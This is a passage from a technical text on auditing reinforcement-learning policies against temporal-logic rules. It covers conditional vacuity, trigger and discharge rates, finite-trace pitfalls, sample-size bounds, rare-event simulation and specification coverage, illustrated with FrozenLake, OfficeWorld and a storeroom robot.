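| hole | true | unsatisfiable | 0 | 0 |
| reset | false | F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act | 0 | 1 |
| act | true | F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G F reset | 0 | 0 |

The two paths' results differ only in the row for reset. If reset is impossible, the third part of the formula requires that act never happen. The path through act violates this requirement, so it had to visit the reset cell to satisfy the formula. The other path never reaches act, so it would satisfy the formula even if the agent could not reset.

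The zeros for goal and hole carry no information about the policy. No trace can satisfy F false or G ¬true, so every successful trace is a witness for these occurrences. Bacchiani flags "root-necessary" occurrences, which appear to include these, as sanity checks rather than ordinary evidence. An auditor who averaged V over all four occurrences would give the avoiding path a score of 0.25, making it look mostly non-vacuous. The zeros for act come from how the formula behaves on finite traces.

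In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, a deterministic policy produces a single trace, so V can only be 0 or 1. If a stochastic policy instead chooses between the two paths at the start and takes the avoiding one with probability q, V for reset is q.

A noisier example shows how the measure handles exploration. Imagine 1,000 episodes of an agent whose preferred path avoids act:

- In 900 episodes it reaches the goal without touching act.
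- In 10 it strays onto act, later visits reset and reaches the goal.
- In 5 it strays onto act and reaches the goal without a reset.
- In 85 it falls into a hole.

The agent satisfies the formula in 910 episodes, 10 of which are witnesses for reset, so V is 1 − 10/910, or about 0.989. The ten accidental witnesses lower the score by about one percentage point, whereas an auditor looking for a single witness would have judged the result non-vacuous.

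### Vacuity as a ratio

Dividing 900 by 910 gives the same figure, because the strengthened formula φ′ holds in 900 episodes and the original formula φ holds in 910. This works in general because every trace that satisfies φ′ also satisfies φ.

The entailment follows by induction on the structure of the formula. Since false entails everything, it entails any subformula it replaces. The operators "and", "or", X, F, G and U all preserve entailment, so if α′ entails α at every step, then G α′ entails G α. Negation reverses it. Replacing an occurrence under an even number of negations with false therefore gives a φ′ that entails φ. An occurrence under an odd number has to be replaced with true instead, which every formula entails. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) proves the case for false by structural induction, on formulas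 in which negations appear only directly before propositions. Ben-David and Kupferman use the same fact when they observe that a strengthened formula is never more probable than the original.

Given the entailment, the traces that satisfy φ split into two groups, those that also satisfy φ′ and the witnesses. The probability of a witness is therefore Pr(φ) − Pr(φ′), where both probabilities are over the policy's traces. Substituting this into the definition gives

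V = 1 − (Pr(φ) − Pr(φ′)) / Pr(φ) = Pr(φ′) / Pr(φ).

This identity follows from Bacchiani's definition by a short derivation, though he does not state it. Both terms are satisfaction probabilities, so conditional vacuity needs no special machinery. Anyone who can compute one term on the product MDP can compute the other by swapping in a monitor for φ′. Both calculations must use the same policy, because training a second policy on φ′ would answer a different question.

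The identity also shows why averaging V across policies can mislead. Suppose one trained agent succeeds in every episode by avoidance, so V = 1, while another succeeds in 10% of episodes and exercises the obligation each time, so V = 0. The mean of the two scores is 0.5. But if we pool equal numbers of episodes from each agent, about 91% of the successes are vacuous (1 out of 1.1), because the first agent contributes ten times as many. An audit should therefore state whether its figure weights agents equally or successes equally.

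### Trigger rate and discharge rate

For a single conditional rule such as G(act → F reset), two simpler quantities determine V. The trigger rate t is the share of all episodes in which the trigger occurs at least once. The discharge rate d is the share of triggered episodes in which the agent meets every obligation it has triggered.

In these terms, the satisfaction probability from the earlier discussion of risk is

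P = 1 − t + td.

The strengthened formula for reset is G ¬act, and it holds with probability 1 − t. By the ratio identity,

V = (1 − t) / (1 − t + td).

The table applies these formulas to three policies.

| Policy | t | d | Satisfaction probability | Conditional vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never triggers the rule | 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| Triggers it rarely and discharges half the time | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
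| Triggers it in half of episodes and never discharges | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Conditional vacuity, V, is 1 both for a policy that never triggers the rule and for one that always fails after triggering it. This is because V is computed only from successes, and both policies succeed only when the trigger is absent. V therefore can't distinguish a policy whose behavior after a trigger has never been observed from one that has repeatedly failed to discharge the obligation.

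The policy in the middle row looks almost as good as the avoiding one on satisfaction and vacuity, but it fails half of the obligations it triggers. In a setting where the trigger occurred in every episode and discharge rates stayed the same, its satisfaction probability would fall from 0.99 to 0.5, and that of the policy in the bottom row would fall to 0. The audit supports no such prediction for the avoiding policy.

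For a lone rule, an auditor can in principle recover both rates from the satisfaction probability P and the conditional vacuity V, as long as the trigger sometimes occurs:

t = 1 − VP and d = P(1 − V) / (1 − VP).

This calculation works badly for the policies of most interest. If an auditor reports P = 0.99 and V = 0.99, each rounded to two decimals, the discharge rate could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.75, because the calculation divides one small difference by another. Reporting t and d directly avoids the problem, and an auditor can estimate both from sampled episodes.

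A low V does not show that the agent is reliable. An agent that triggers the rule in every episode and fails to discharge it in 90% of them still has V = 0, because all its successes are witnesses. For a lone rule, a low trigger rate t always produces a high V. Since P is at most 1, V is at least 1 − t, so a policy that triggers the rule in 1% of episodes has a V of at least 0.99 however well it handles those episodes.

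The formulas need an adjustment when the rule is one part of a longer specification, as in FrozenLake. Suppose an agent crosses act in half of its episodes, always visits reset afterwards, and then always falls into a hole. In the other half it avoids act and reaches the goal. For the conditional rule alone, t is 0.5 and d is 1, which would give V = 0.5. But V for the whole formula is 1, because every episode that reaches the goal without touching a hole also avoids act. Measuring t and d only among episodes that satisfy the rest of the specification gives the correct value, because t is then 0. The figures for all episodes are still useful because they show that this agent can reset and that it fails by falling into holes.

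### Formulas on finite traces

Checking act for vacuity, instead of reset, is a problem on finite traces because replacing act with true turns the conditional rule G(act → F reset) into G F reset. Like G F grant, that formula constrains only the last step of the trace. De Giacomo and Vardi note this surprising result in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, and add that F G reset means the same thing. They conclude that directly nesting "always" and "eventually" is not meaningful on finite traces, while the conditional form still has an interesting meaning.

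For the lone rule, the conditional vacuity of act is the probability that the episode ends with a reset, divided by the satisfaction probability. An agent that resets at every step except the last scores 0, as if its resets depended on act, while one that resets only at the last step scores 1. Adding one step to the episode could reverse either score. A simpler way to find out whether an agent resets regardless of act is to count how often it resets in episodes where act never occurs.

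The check for reset does not have this defect. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, call a formula insensitive to infiniteness if its truth value stays the same when the finite trace is extended with an endless series of "end" steps, at which every other proposition is false. They used a model checker to confirm that the pattern behind the request rule has this property. The added steps contain neither act nor reset, so by their definition the strengthened formula G ¬act also has the property, but G F reset does not.

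When episodes are finite, some specifications can be satisfied only by avoiding the events that trigger their requirements. De Giacomo and colleagues give an example in which every a must lead to a b, every b must lead to an a, the two never occur together, and a occurs at least once. An infinite trace can satisfy this by alternating a and b forever, but no finite trace can, because the last event has no response. Without the requirement that a occur, a finite trace can satisfy the rest only if it contains neither a nor b. A courier who must follow each collection with a delivery, and each delivery with a new collection, can comply in a finite episode only by making no collections or deliveries. Every policy that ever succeeds under such a specification has V = 1 for the required response, whatever its reward.

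A rule that something must persist can have the same effect. Gurfinkel and Chechik discuss the property "if p is true now, it will remain true in the next state", which in linear-time form is G(p → X p). On a finite trace, the strong next operator makes X p false at the last step, so p must be false there and therefore at every earlier step, which makes the rule equivalent to G ¬p. A weak next operator removes the problem because it is true at the last step, where no step follows. De Giacomo and colleagues make this repair to a pattern from the process-modelling language Declare, because the pattern's usual formula changes meaning on finite traces.

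The end of the episode can also lower the discharge rate, even if the policy has no fault. Suppose a request arrives at a random step of a 20-step episode, and a grant takes eight more steps to obtain. Only requests in the first 12 steps leave enough time, so d cannot exceed 0.6. An agent that controls its own requests can avoid making late ones, and its lower trigger rate would then reflect sensible planning.

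### Repeated subformulas

The calculations above replace one occurrence at a time, which can mislead when a subformula appears more than once. In OfficeWorld, another grid task that Bacchiani audits, the agent has to bring coffee and mail to an office and may collect them in either order. The formula joins the branches "coffee, then mail, then office" and "mail, then coffee, then office" with "or". An agent that always collects coffee first gets V = 0 for coffee in the first branch and V = 1 for coffee in the second, which fairly describes an agent that never uses the second branch.

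Suppose instead that an agent collects coffee, then mail, then coffee again before going to the office. Its trace satisfies both branches. Replacing either occurrence of coffee in the formula with false leaves the other branch intact, so both occurrences have V = 1, although no agent could complete the task without coffee. Both occurrences have positive polarity, so the auditor can replace them with false together. The formula then becomes unsatisfiable and V is 0, which is correct for coffee as a whole. This example supports the argument by Armoni and colleagues that engineers need to check both individual occurrences and the whole subformula.

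When ψ occurs with opposite polarities, replacing it with a single constant is not enough, so we use Armoni and colleagues' universally quantified variable instead. For a stochastic policy, a successful trace is vacuous in ψ if φ still holds on that trace for every possible pattern of true and false in place of ψ. The actual pattern of ψ is one of these, so the quantified formula entails φ and the ratio identity still applies, with the quantified formula in the numerator. This extension is again derived from the definitions.

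The number of patterns doubles with each step, to more than a million on a 20-step trace, but an auditor need not try them one by one. An automaton can read the trace and keep track of every monitor state that some sequence of values for the variable could reach. If none of the states reachable at the end is rejecting, then no pattern violates φ, so ψ was idle on that trace.

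## Measuring how often a policy triggers its obligations

The trigger rate, the discharge rate and conditional vacuity describe every trace a policy might generate, but an auditor usually has only a sample of episodes (rollouts). To estimate these quantities, the auditor needs a log of each episode and has to decide what to count. If triggers are rare, a reliable estimate can take hundreds of thousands of episodes.

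### Logging an episode

The two-state monitor for the request rule tells an auditor whether an episode satisfied the rule. It can't separate an episode without requests from one in which the agent granted every request, because both end in the clear state. Running the strengthened formula, G ¬req, on the same trace separates them. Its monitor only has to remember whether a request has occurred, and the two monitors together have three reachable states:

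- Silent: there has been no request so far.
- Owing: there has been a request, and no grant has come since.
- Settled: there has been a request, and a grant came with or after the latest one.

Suppose a episodes end in silent, b in owing and c in settled. For a lone rule, the estimates are

t = (b + c) / (a + b + c), d = c / (b + c) and V = a / (a + c).

These follow from the definitions of the three quantities. If the rule is part of a longer specification, the auditor also monitors the other parts and computes V only from episodes that satisfy all of them.

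The final state does not show why an episode failed, so the log should also record the step of each trigger and discharge and the reason the episode ended. A rule with a deadline can be violated in the middle of an episode, but the request rule has no deadline, so an unanswered request stays pending until the last step and only then counts as a failure. An agent that ignored a request for 15 steps and one that received a request on the last step both end in the owing state. If a grant takes eight steps to obtain, the auditor can compute a second discharge rate from only the episodes in which every request came with at least eight steps left.

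### Episodes, steps and requests

Process mining researchers check rules against records of business or clinical processes, and they face the same choice of what to count. In *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications*, Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues (2023) label each event in a trace as satisfying a rule, violating it or leaving it unaffected. One rule in their worked example has the same form as the request rule. The table shows their log of 45 traces, with the events renamed.

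| Copies of the trace | Steps | Requests | Requests later granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 6 | 0 | none to grant |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | none to grant |

A request occurs in 28 of the 45 episodes (62%) but on only 40 of the 344 steps (12%). Cecconi and colleagues give the share of steps as 10% because they compute it for each trace and then average across traces, so a three-step trace counts as much as a ten-step one. The discharge rate is 79% by episode, since the agent grants every request in 22 of the 28 triggered episodes, and 85% by request, since it grants 34 of the 40.

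The discharge rate depends on how the auditor counts obligations. In the trace with three requests, a single grant answers the first two. If the auditor counts each unbroken stretch in the owing state as one obligation, rather than each request, the agent discharges 28 of 34, or 82%.

The gap between the per-request and per-episode rates can be much wider. Suppose an agent grants all 100 requests in one episode and ignores the only request in each of nine others. It has granted 92% of requests but discharged its obligations in only 10% of episodes. The per-episode rate corresponds to the satisfaction probability, because one unanswered request fails an episode. The per-request rate may be more useful to someone who will deploy the agent where requests arrive at a different rate.

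Averaging across rules can also mislead. In another example from Cecconi and colleagues, one rule is triggered 100 times and never broken, while a second is triggered twice and broken once. The average of the two success rates is 75%, although only one of the 102 triggers led to a violation. Pooling the triggers gives 99%, which hides that the second rule was broken on half its triggers, so an auditor should report each rule separately. Cecconi and colleagues leave the success rate undefined for traces without a trigger.

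Logic alone doesn't determine which part of a rule is the trigger. G(req → F grant) is equivalent to G(G ¬grant → ¬req), which means that once no more grants are coming, there must be no requests. In the second form the trigger is G ¬grant, which occurs in every episode that does not end with a grant, including episodes where nothing happens. Cecconi and colleagues have the user declare the trigger, which removes the ambiguity.

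### Rollouts as a test suite

An auditor can treat a set of rollouts as a test suite. Ball and Kupferman define weak vacuity as the case where part of the specification makes no difference on the tests in a suite. Weak vacuity may indicate strong vacuity, where no test could make that part matter, or the suite may need more tests.

To check a suite for weak vacuity, the auditor evaluates the strengthened formula for each occurrence in the original formula on every trace. Ball and Kupferman prove that this takes polynomial time, because checking one formula on one trace does and the number of occurrences is at most the length of the formula. The FrozenLake formula has four propositions, so checking it on 1,000 rollouts takes 5,000 evaluations, including those of the original formula. For a subformula that may occur several times, they show only that the check is in PSPACE, the class of problems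 solvable with polynomial memory but perhaps exponential time. They also describe a version that checks for unused monitor transitions, which is a form of specification coverage.

Their system is a deterministic circuit whose inputs the tester chooses, whereas in a reinforcement learning rollout the policy chooses the actions and the rest is random. "No test could trigger the clause" can therefore mean that this policy never triggers it, or that no policy could in this environment. More rollouts of the same policy provide evidence only about the first possibility, while the environmental floor addresses the second. The advantage of rollouts over hand-picked tests is that they are random samples, so when none of them triggers the clause, an auditor can calculate how strong that evidence is.

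### How many episodes are enough

If the true trigger rate is t, the probability that n independent episodes contain no trigger is (1 − t)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for t gives

t = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 silent episodes, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the trigger rate is at most 0.3%. A policy with that rate would still trigger the rule about 3,000 times in a million episodes, and the log contains no evidence of what it would do next.

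*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval for estimating probabilities from simulated runs. This interval gives the same 3/n bound if the whole 5% error is put on the upper side. The paper's two-sided version splits the error between the two sides and gives about 3.7/n.

The choice of confidence interval matters most for rare triggers. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, has zero width when the sample contains no triggers, so it contains only a trigger rate of 0. Budde and colleagues show a related failure when estimating an average that depends on a rare, large reward. With 500 runs, a nominal 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, which is also the chance that 500 runs include at least one outcome of probability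 0.001.

The 3/n bound assumes independent episodes, and it covers only the policy, starting conditions and exploration setting that generated them. Three mistakes are easy to make here:

- Treating steps as independent. A thousand silent episodes of 20 steps do not justify a bound of 3/20,000 per step, because a trigger may occupy a whole episode when it occurs at all.
- Repeating a deterministic episode. If the policy, the environment and the start are all fixed, the second rollout is a copy of the first, and one rollout settles the matter.
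- Generalising from one trained policy to the training method. Bacchiani trained five policies under each reward scheme on a version of Taxi, a pickup-and-delivery task, with a rule about maintenance visits. None of them ever triggered the rule. For any one scheme, five runs leave an upper bound of 45% on the share of training runs that would produce a triggering policy.

An auditor who checks 20 rules on the same silent episodes and wants all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence should use 6/n instead of 3/n. This allows each bound a 0.25% chance of being wrong.

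Estimating the discharge rate takes more episodes, because only triggered episodes count. Collecting m triggered episodes takes m/t rollouts on average, where t is the trigger rate. With t = 0.001 and m = 100, that is 100,000 rollouts, and a 95% chance of collecting all 100 requires about 117,000.

A hundred triggered episodes still give only a rough estimate. If the agent discharges its obligations in 95 of them, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 89% to 98%. To show with 95% confidence that the discharge rate is at least 99%, the auditor needs about 300 triggered episodes with no failures, or about 300,000 rollouts at this trigger rate. Budde and colleagues calculate that estimating any probability to within one percentage point takes up to 9,701 samples, which here would mean almost ten million rollouts.

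Budde and colleagues warn that sampling until the interval looks narrow enough makes the stated confidence wrong, even with Clopper–Pearson intervals, because the estimate and the interval's width are correlated. They describe a sound alternative in which a pilot sample uses part of the allowed error to give a rough estimate, from which the researcher calculates the size of the main sample. Stopping after a preset number of triggered episodes is also valid for estimating the discharge rate, because each triggered episode is still an independent trial of whether the agent discharges its obligations.

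### Exact computation and rare-event methods

An auditor who knows the environment's transition probabilities and can list its states can compute how often a policy triggers its obligations without sampling. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which chance alone determines the next state. Storm, the tool explained in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), computes the probabilities of temporal properties on such chains to a stated precision. The paper's main example, a children's board game, has about 22,500 states in its full version. Adding the three-state monitor for a request rule would give at most 67,500 states.

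For episodes with a fixed number of steps, the forward recursion given earlier for the product MDP is enough. After the last step, the probabilities of silent, owing and settled give t, d and V in the same way as the counts a, b and c do. This can distinguish a trigger rate of zero from a rate of one in a billion, which no practical sample can. If the auditor only wants to know whether the policy can ever trigger the rule, the exact probabilities don't matter, and a search through the transitions with positive probability will find a triggering state if one is reachable.

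All of Bacchiani's learner experiments use environments small enough for exact computation. For larger ones, Bacchiani suggests running the same monitor on sampled trajectories and reporting satisfaction probability and conditional vacuity with confidence intervals. This is a form of statistical model checking, which estimates a property's probability from random runs and gives a guarantee on the estimate. It needs a simulator but not a list of states, so it suits environments too large to enumerate. However, whether the guarantee is sound depends on the tool. Budde and colleagues found that five of eight tools used a sound method for probabilities by default when the user fixed the number of runs, but only two of ten did when the user fixed the precision.

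Statistical model checking still needs many runs when triggers are rare. Importance sampling is one of two rare-event simulation methods that reduce this number. It changes the model's probabilities so that the trigger happens more often, then weights each run to correct for the change. If the policy is deterministic, an auditor can change only the environment's probabilities, because a run containing an action that the policy never takes would have weight zero.

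Importance splitting keeps the original probabilities and spends more runs on states that seem more likely to lead to the rare event. In *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025), an importance function gives these states higher numbers. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes Fixed Effort, a variant that starts each new batch of runs from the states where earlier runs reached the next level of importance. Multiplying the shares of runs that succeed at each level gives the probability of the event.

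Suppose a trigger has probability 0.001, and the auditor divides the path to it into three levels that a run passes with probability 0.1 each. With 1,000 runs per level, the relative standard error is about 16%, compared with 58% for 3,000 ordinary episodes. This calculation assumes that all states at a level are equally likely to lead to the next. In practice, the efficiency depends strongly on where the auditor places the levels. The simulator must also be able to save and restore its state, along with any memory the policy keeps.

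For a rule with a deadline, the levels may have to account for time. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* addresses the failure of earlier methods on events that are rare because of their timing. Neither kind of rare-event simulation can produce a trigger that has probability zero under the policy.

### Triggers during training

An auditor needs a log of triggers and discharges during training to see how much practice the agent had with an obligation, because an evaluation log covers only the finished policy. Suppose exploration triggers a rule in 1% of 10,000 training episodes, and the untrained agent discharges the obligation by chance once in every 50 attempts. The agent then has about two successful examples to learn from. It may still earn the highest possible return by avoiding the trigger, while its value estimates for the states after a trigger stay close to their initial values.

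The training log can help explain why a policy doesn't trigger an obligation in evaluation. If the agent triggered the obligation thousands of times and learned to meet it reliably before the triggers stopped, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, and the agent may have learned that avoiding triggers gave a higher return. If it failed to meet the obligation after most triggers, it may have learned to avoid a risk it couldn't manage. If there were hardly any triggers, the agent had little chance to learn the obligation, and nobody should rely on it to meet one after deployment. These explanations are inferences from the incentives described earlier, and the log alone cannot prove them.

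The auditor should report training rates for successive blocks of episodes, because the policy changes during training. Early triggers may be accidents of exploration, and recording whether a random action led to each trigger would help identify these accidents. The 3/n bound does not apply to a training log, because the log's episodes come from many policies.

### Timed rules on real-valued signals

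The logs above assume that each proposition is either true or false at each step. A robot or a car produces continuous signals such as speed, and its rules often contain time limits. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, extend vacuity checks to these cases. They turn each signal into propositions with thresholds, such as "speed is above 100", and attach time intervals to the temporal operators. In the rule

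G[0,5](req → F[0,10] ack),

every request in the first five seconds needs an acknowledgment within ten seconds.

A request at second seven does not trigger this rule, so it isn't enough to search the whole signal for requests. Dokhanchi and colleagues calculate an effective interval for each part of the formula, the period in which that part can affect the result. They begin with [0,0] for the whole formula and work inwards. Logical connectives such as "and" or "if" leave the interval unchanged, while each temporal operator adds its limits to the interval's. In one of their examples, a G[1,2] contains a G[4,6], which contains a condition c. The effective interval of c is [5,8], because 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 6 = 8. A signal satisfies the rule vacuously with respect to c if c is false throughout that interval. The check takes polynomial time.

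Dokhanchi and colleagues measured how often requirements were triggered in tests of a simulated automatic transmission. A testing tool searched for inputs that would make the car break its requirements. One requirement forbade returning to second gear within 2.5 seconds of a shift from second to first. In 1,989 of 2,000 runs that shift never occurred, making those runs vacuous, so only 11 runs could have revealed a violation. For a rule about what happens after any shift into first gear, 1,994 of 2,000 runs were vacuous. A third rule, triggered when engine speed stays low throughout the run, was vacuous in 60 of 214. These figures show how little of a large test suite may test a rule, but they don't estimate how often normal driving would trigger it, because the tool chose its inputs by searching for violations.

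The same researchers recommend testing directly for an absent trigger instead of replacing individual propositions. They argue that any trace satisfying a formula that contains "or" also satisfies at least one version with a proposition, or its negation, replaced by false. The request rule is a counterexample. The four-step trace with a request at the second step and a grant at the third satisfies the rule but fails both versions, G ¬req and G F grant. Their proof covers only a single moment, whereas this trace satisfies the rule at some steps because there is no request and at others because of the grant.

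Their recommendation still makes sense when an agent can meet an obligation in more than one way. If every request needs a grant or a refusal, replacing "grant" with false will flag an episode as vacuous when the agent refused, even though the trigger occurred and the agent responded. Replacing the whole response with false avoids this problem and is equivalent to checking directly for an absent trigger.

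Some formulas are faulty before any policy runs. Dokhanchi and colleagues checked 87 human-written specifications for a set of driving tasks and found logical problems in 19. Five were impossible to satisfy or impossible to violate, nine contained redundant parts, and five contained parts that could never affect the result. In a separate survey, a respondent with a background in formal logic had to express that a car will exceed a speed of 100 within 30 seconds and stay above it for 20 seconds. The respondent wrote "if" where the task needed "and", which produced a formula that every signal satisfies, so any policy audited against it would have a satisfaction probability of 1.

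## Coverage of the specification and coverage of the policy

Trigger and discharge rates describe one conditional rule at a time. A longer specification becomes a monitor with many transitions, and specification coverage measures how many of them a policy's traces use. A policy can have high specification coverage and still make decisions that no rule constrains. Behaviour coverage identifies those decisions by changing them and checking whether the satisfaction probability changes.

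### Removing a transition from the monitor

Ball and Kupferman define specification coverage for monitors that get stuck as soon as a trace violates the specification. The tester removes one transition from the monitor and runs the test suite again. If every trace still passes, the transition made no difference, and the suite passes vacuously. With a deterministic monitor, the tester doesn't need to rerun the suite, because removing a transition causes exactly the traces that use it to fail. Instead, the tester marks each transition that a trace takes and checks for unmarked ones at the end.

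In their example, a circuit must acknowledge every request within two steps. Three tests exercise every transition of the circuit, and all pass. The monitor's diagram has five arrows, and the tests use all of them. But one arrow can stand for several labels. Counting each label separately gives ten transitions, and the tests use only five. The unused ones include all three that read an acknowledgment without a request. The circuit can't produce that label because it acknowledges only at steps where a request is also present. It therefore never acknowledges a lone request, and a test with a single request would have revealed the bug.

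The same idea works for a policy's rollouts if removing a transition means failing every trace that uses it. This definition is needed because the monitor for G(req → F grant) accepts or rejects only at the last step, so it never gets stuck. Removing a transition this way gives a stricter specification that entails the original. By the ratio identity derived earlier for conditional vacuity, the share of successful episodes that do not use the transition is the probability of satisfying the stricter specification divided by the probability of satisfying the original. This is a short derivation, not a published result. On the product MDP, the auditor computes the numerator by deleting the probability that flows through the transition.

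These shares matter because in a plain count, as in a search for a single witness, one occurrence is enough. Suppose one policy makes a request in every episode and obtains the grant two steps later, while another does so in only 1% of episodes. After a few hundred rollouts, both will probably have used all four arrows of the two-state monitor. Weighted by successful episodes, three of the four arrows score 100% for the first policy and 1% for the second. Weighting by steps is less informative. In a 20-step episode with one such request, the monitor loops in its clear state for 17 steps, so even the policy that always makes a request appears to use little besides that loop.

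### Why the score depends on the monitor

Two monitors can accept the same traces and still give different coverage scores. The silent, owing and settled states used earlier for logging also form a monitor for the request rule, if silent and settled both count as accepting. The table compares this three-state monitor with the two-state monitor for three policies. Each request occurs once, somewhere in the middle of the episode.

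| Policy | Two states, by arrow | Two states, by label | Three states, by arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a request | 1 of 4 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
| Obtains the grant at the same step | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 7 |
| Obtains the grant two steps later | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 7 |

The policy in the last row scores 100%, 50% or 71%, depending on the monitor and the method of counting. The other two rows show a worse problem. When coverage is counted by arrow on the two-state monitor, a policy that obtains every grant immediately gets the same score as one that never makes a request, because neither ever leaves the clear state.

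Every LTLf formula has a unique smallest deterministic monitor, and using it would make scores comparable. For the request rule, however, that monitor has only two states and merges silent with settled, so an auditor checking for avoidance can't tell them apart. It seems better to choose a monitor that records whether the trigger occurred, count by label, and compare only policies scored on the same monitor.

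Some transitions are also unreachable. *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) measures the share of an automaton's states and transitions that tests reach, for timed requirements on real-valued signals. It compares two small systems against the same requirement. The system that violates the requirement has higher state coverage because it reaches every state, including the error state. The correct system reaches at most 60% of the states, however much it is tested, because it never enters the error state and always responds immediately, although the requirement allows a delay of one step.

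An auditor should therefore leave error transitions out of the total. Ball and Kupferman similarly count only "hopeful" branches when they check programs, meaning branches that an execution can take and still pass. The auditor should also leave out transitions that the environment rules out. In FrozenLake, no transition that reads goal and hole together can occur, because no cell is both. If the model is known, a search through the product MDP finds every transition that some policy could use. If it isn't, the auditor can only guess the total. Bartocci and colleagues tested an aircraft elevator controller whose automaton had 241 states. Their method, which steers each test towards an unvisited state, reached 110 states in about 13,000 simulations, while random inputs reached 10 in 12,000. They note that when their method fails to reach a transition, this gives confidence that the transition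 is unreachable but doesn't prove it.

The remaining gaps reflect the policy's choices, which may be good. The OfficeWorld task lets the agent collect coffee and mail in either order. A reward machine for it needs five transitions apart from loops: two for the first item, two for the second and one for the office. An agent that always collects coffee first uses three of the five, and if that route is shorter, there is no reason for it to use the others. Unlike a tester, who tries to exercise everything, a trained policy should usually do whatever works best. Low specification coverage therefore means that the rollouts provide no evidence about some parts of the specification, and is not in itself a fault in the policy.

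### Changing one decision

Hoskote and colleagues introduced the earlier definition in 1999, under which a state is covered if flipping a signal there breaks the specification. In *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi criticise the accompanying algorithm because its result depends on how the formula is written. For example, given the tautology q → q, which no change could break, the algorithm reports every state where q holds as covered. They also argue that a coverage check should change only what the system controls, because the environment chooses the inputs and flipping one does not test the system.

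A policy controls only its actions, so the natural test is to replace the action it takes in one state and recompute the satisfaction probability. Doing this separately for each decision is slow. A 16-cell FrozenLake grid with four moves, a two-state monitor and 20 steps has 1,920 possible single-action changes. Action values give the effects of all of them in two passes.

Let Wₜ(s, q) be the probability that the policy π satisfies the formula from environment state s and monitor state q at step t. Let Qₜ(s, q, a) be the same probability if the agent takes action a at that step and follows π afterwards. Start at the end, where W_H(s, q) is 1 if q is accepting and 0 otherwise, and work backwards:

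Qₜ(s, q, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Wₜ₊₁(s′, q′),

Wₜ(s, q) = Σ π(a | s, q, t) · Qₜ(s, q, a).

The upper sum runs over next states s′, where q′ is the monitor state after reading L(s′), and the lower sum runs over actions. The forward recursion given earlier supplies μₜ(s, q), the probability of being in that pair at step t. Replacing the policy's choice there with action a changes the overall satisfaction probability by

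μₜ(s, q) · [Qₜ(s, q, a) − Wₜ(s, q)].

The change affects only episodes that are in the pair (s, q) at step t. Earlier steps are unchanged, and the agent follows π again afterwards. Bacchiani defines action values for ordinary return. With a sparse acceptance reward of 1 and no discounting, expected return equals the satisfaction probability, so the two kinds of value coincide. The use of these values for coverage is derived from Bacchiani's definition. Coverage depends only on which traces satisfy the formula, so equivalent monitors give the same result.

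If the policy does not observe the monitor state, a change at s affects every q at once, and the auditor adds up the terms for each q.

### A robot and a storeroom

Suppose a robot fetches items for visitors, and its whole specification is G(req → F grant). There are four states:

- Lobby, with no label, where the robot starts. It can answer the bell, which leads to asked, or ignore it and stay.
- Asked, labelled req. The robot can fetch the item, which leads to served with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in asked, or it can wait there.
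- Served, labelled grant. The robot can lock the storeroom and return to the lobby, or leave the storeroom open.
- Open, with no label, where the robot stays until the end.

An episode has three steps. The policy answers the bell, fetches and locks up. It has two attempts at fetching, so it satisfies the rule with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The table shows the effect of changing each decision once.

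| Decision | Probability of reaching it | Changed action | Satisfaction from there | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0, lobby | 1 | ignore the bell | 0.90 instead of 0.99 | −0.09 |
| Step 1, asked | 1 | wait | 0.90 instead of 0.99 | −0.09 |
| Step 2, asked | 0.1 | wait | 0 instead of 0.90 | −0.09 |
| Step 2, served | 0.9 | leave the storeroom open | 1 instead of 1 | 0 |

The robot loses one attempt at fetching under each of the first three changes. Leaving the storeroom open does not affect satisfaction, so the specification does not cover the decision in served.

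This matters if the specification is meant to define the whole task. When satisfaction is the only reward, locking up and leaving the storeroom open earn the same return, so training favors neither. Two training runs could produce different habits with the same satisfaction probability of 0.99. Conditional vacuity would not reveal the problem, because a request occurs in every episode and grant matters in every successful one. If the designer labels the open state and adds G ¬open to the specification, the same change lowers the satisfaction probability from 0.99 to 0.09.

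An uncovered decision can have causes other than a mistake in the specification. Chockler and colleagues say that low coverage may mean the specification is incomplete or the system contains redundancies, and a choice between two equally short routes to a goal would give the same result as the storeroom door. For a policy, the difference is also zero when every action fails, as when the robot is in the state `asked` with no steps left to fetch anything. The auditor can recognise this case because W is 0, and should then look at earlier decisions.

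### Changing a decision once or always

The table assumes that the robot makes each change only once. In *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues distinguish flipping a signal at one visit to a state from flipping it at every visit, and show that each test can detect failures that the other misses. For example, a system that always grants satisfies F grant. The formula still holds if one grant is removed, but fails if all of them are. The results are reversed for "always grant or never grant".

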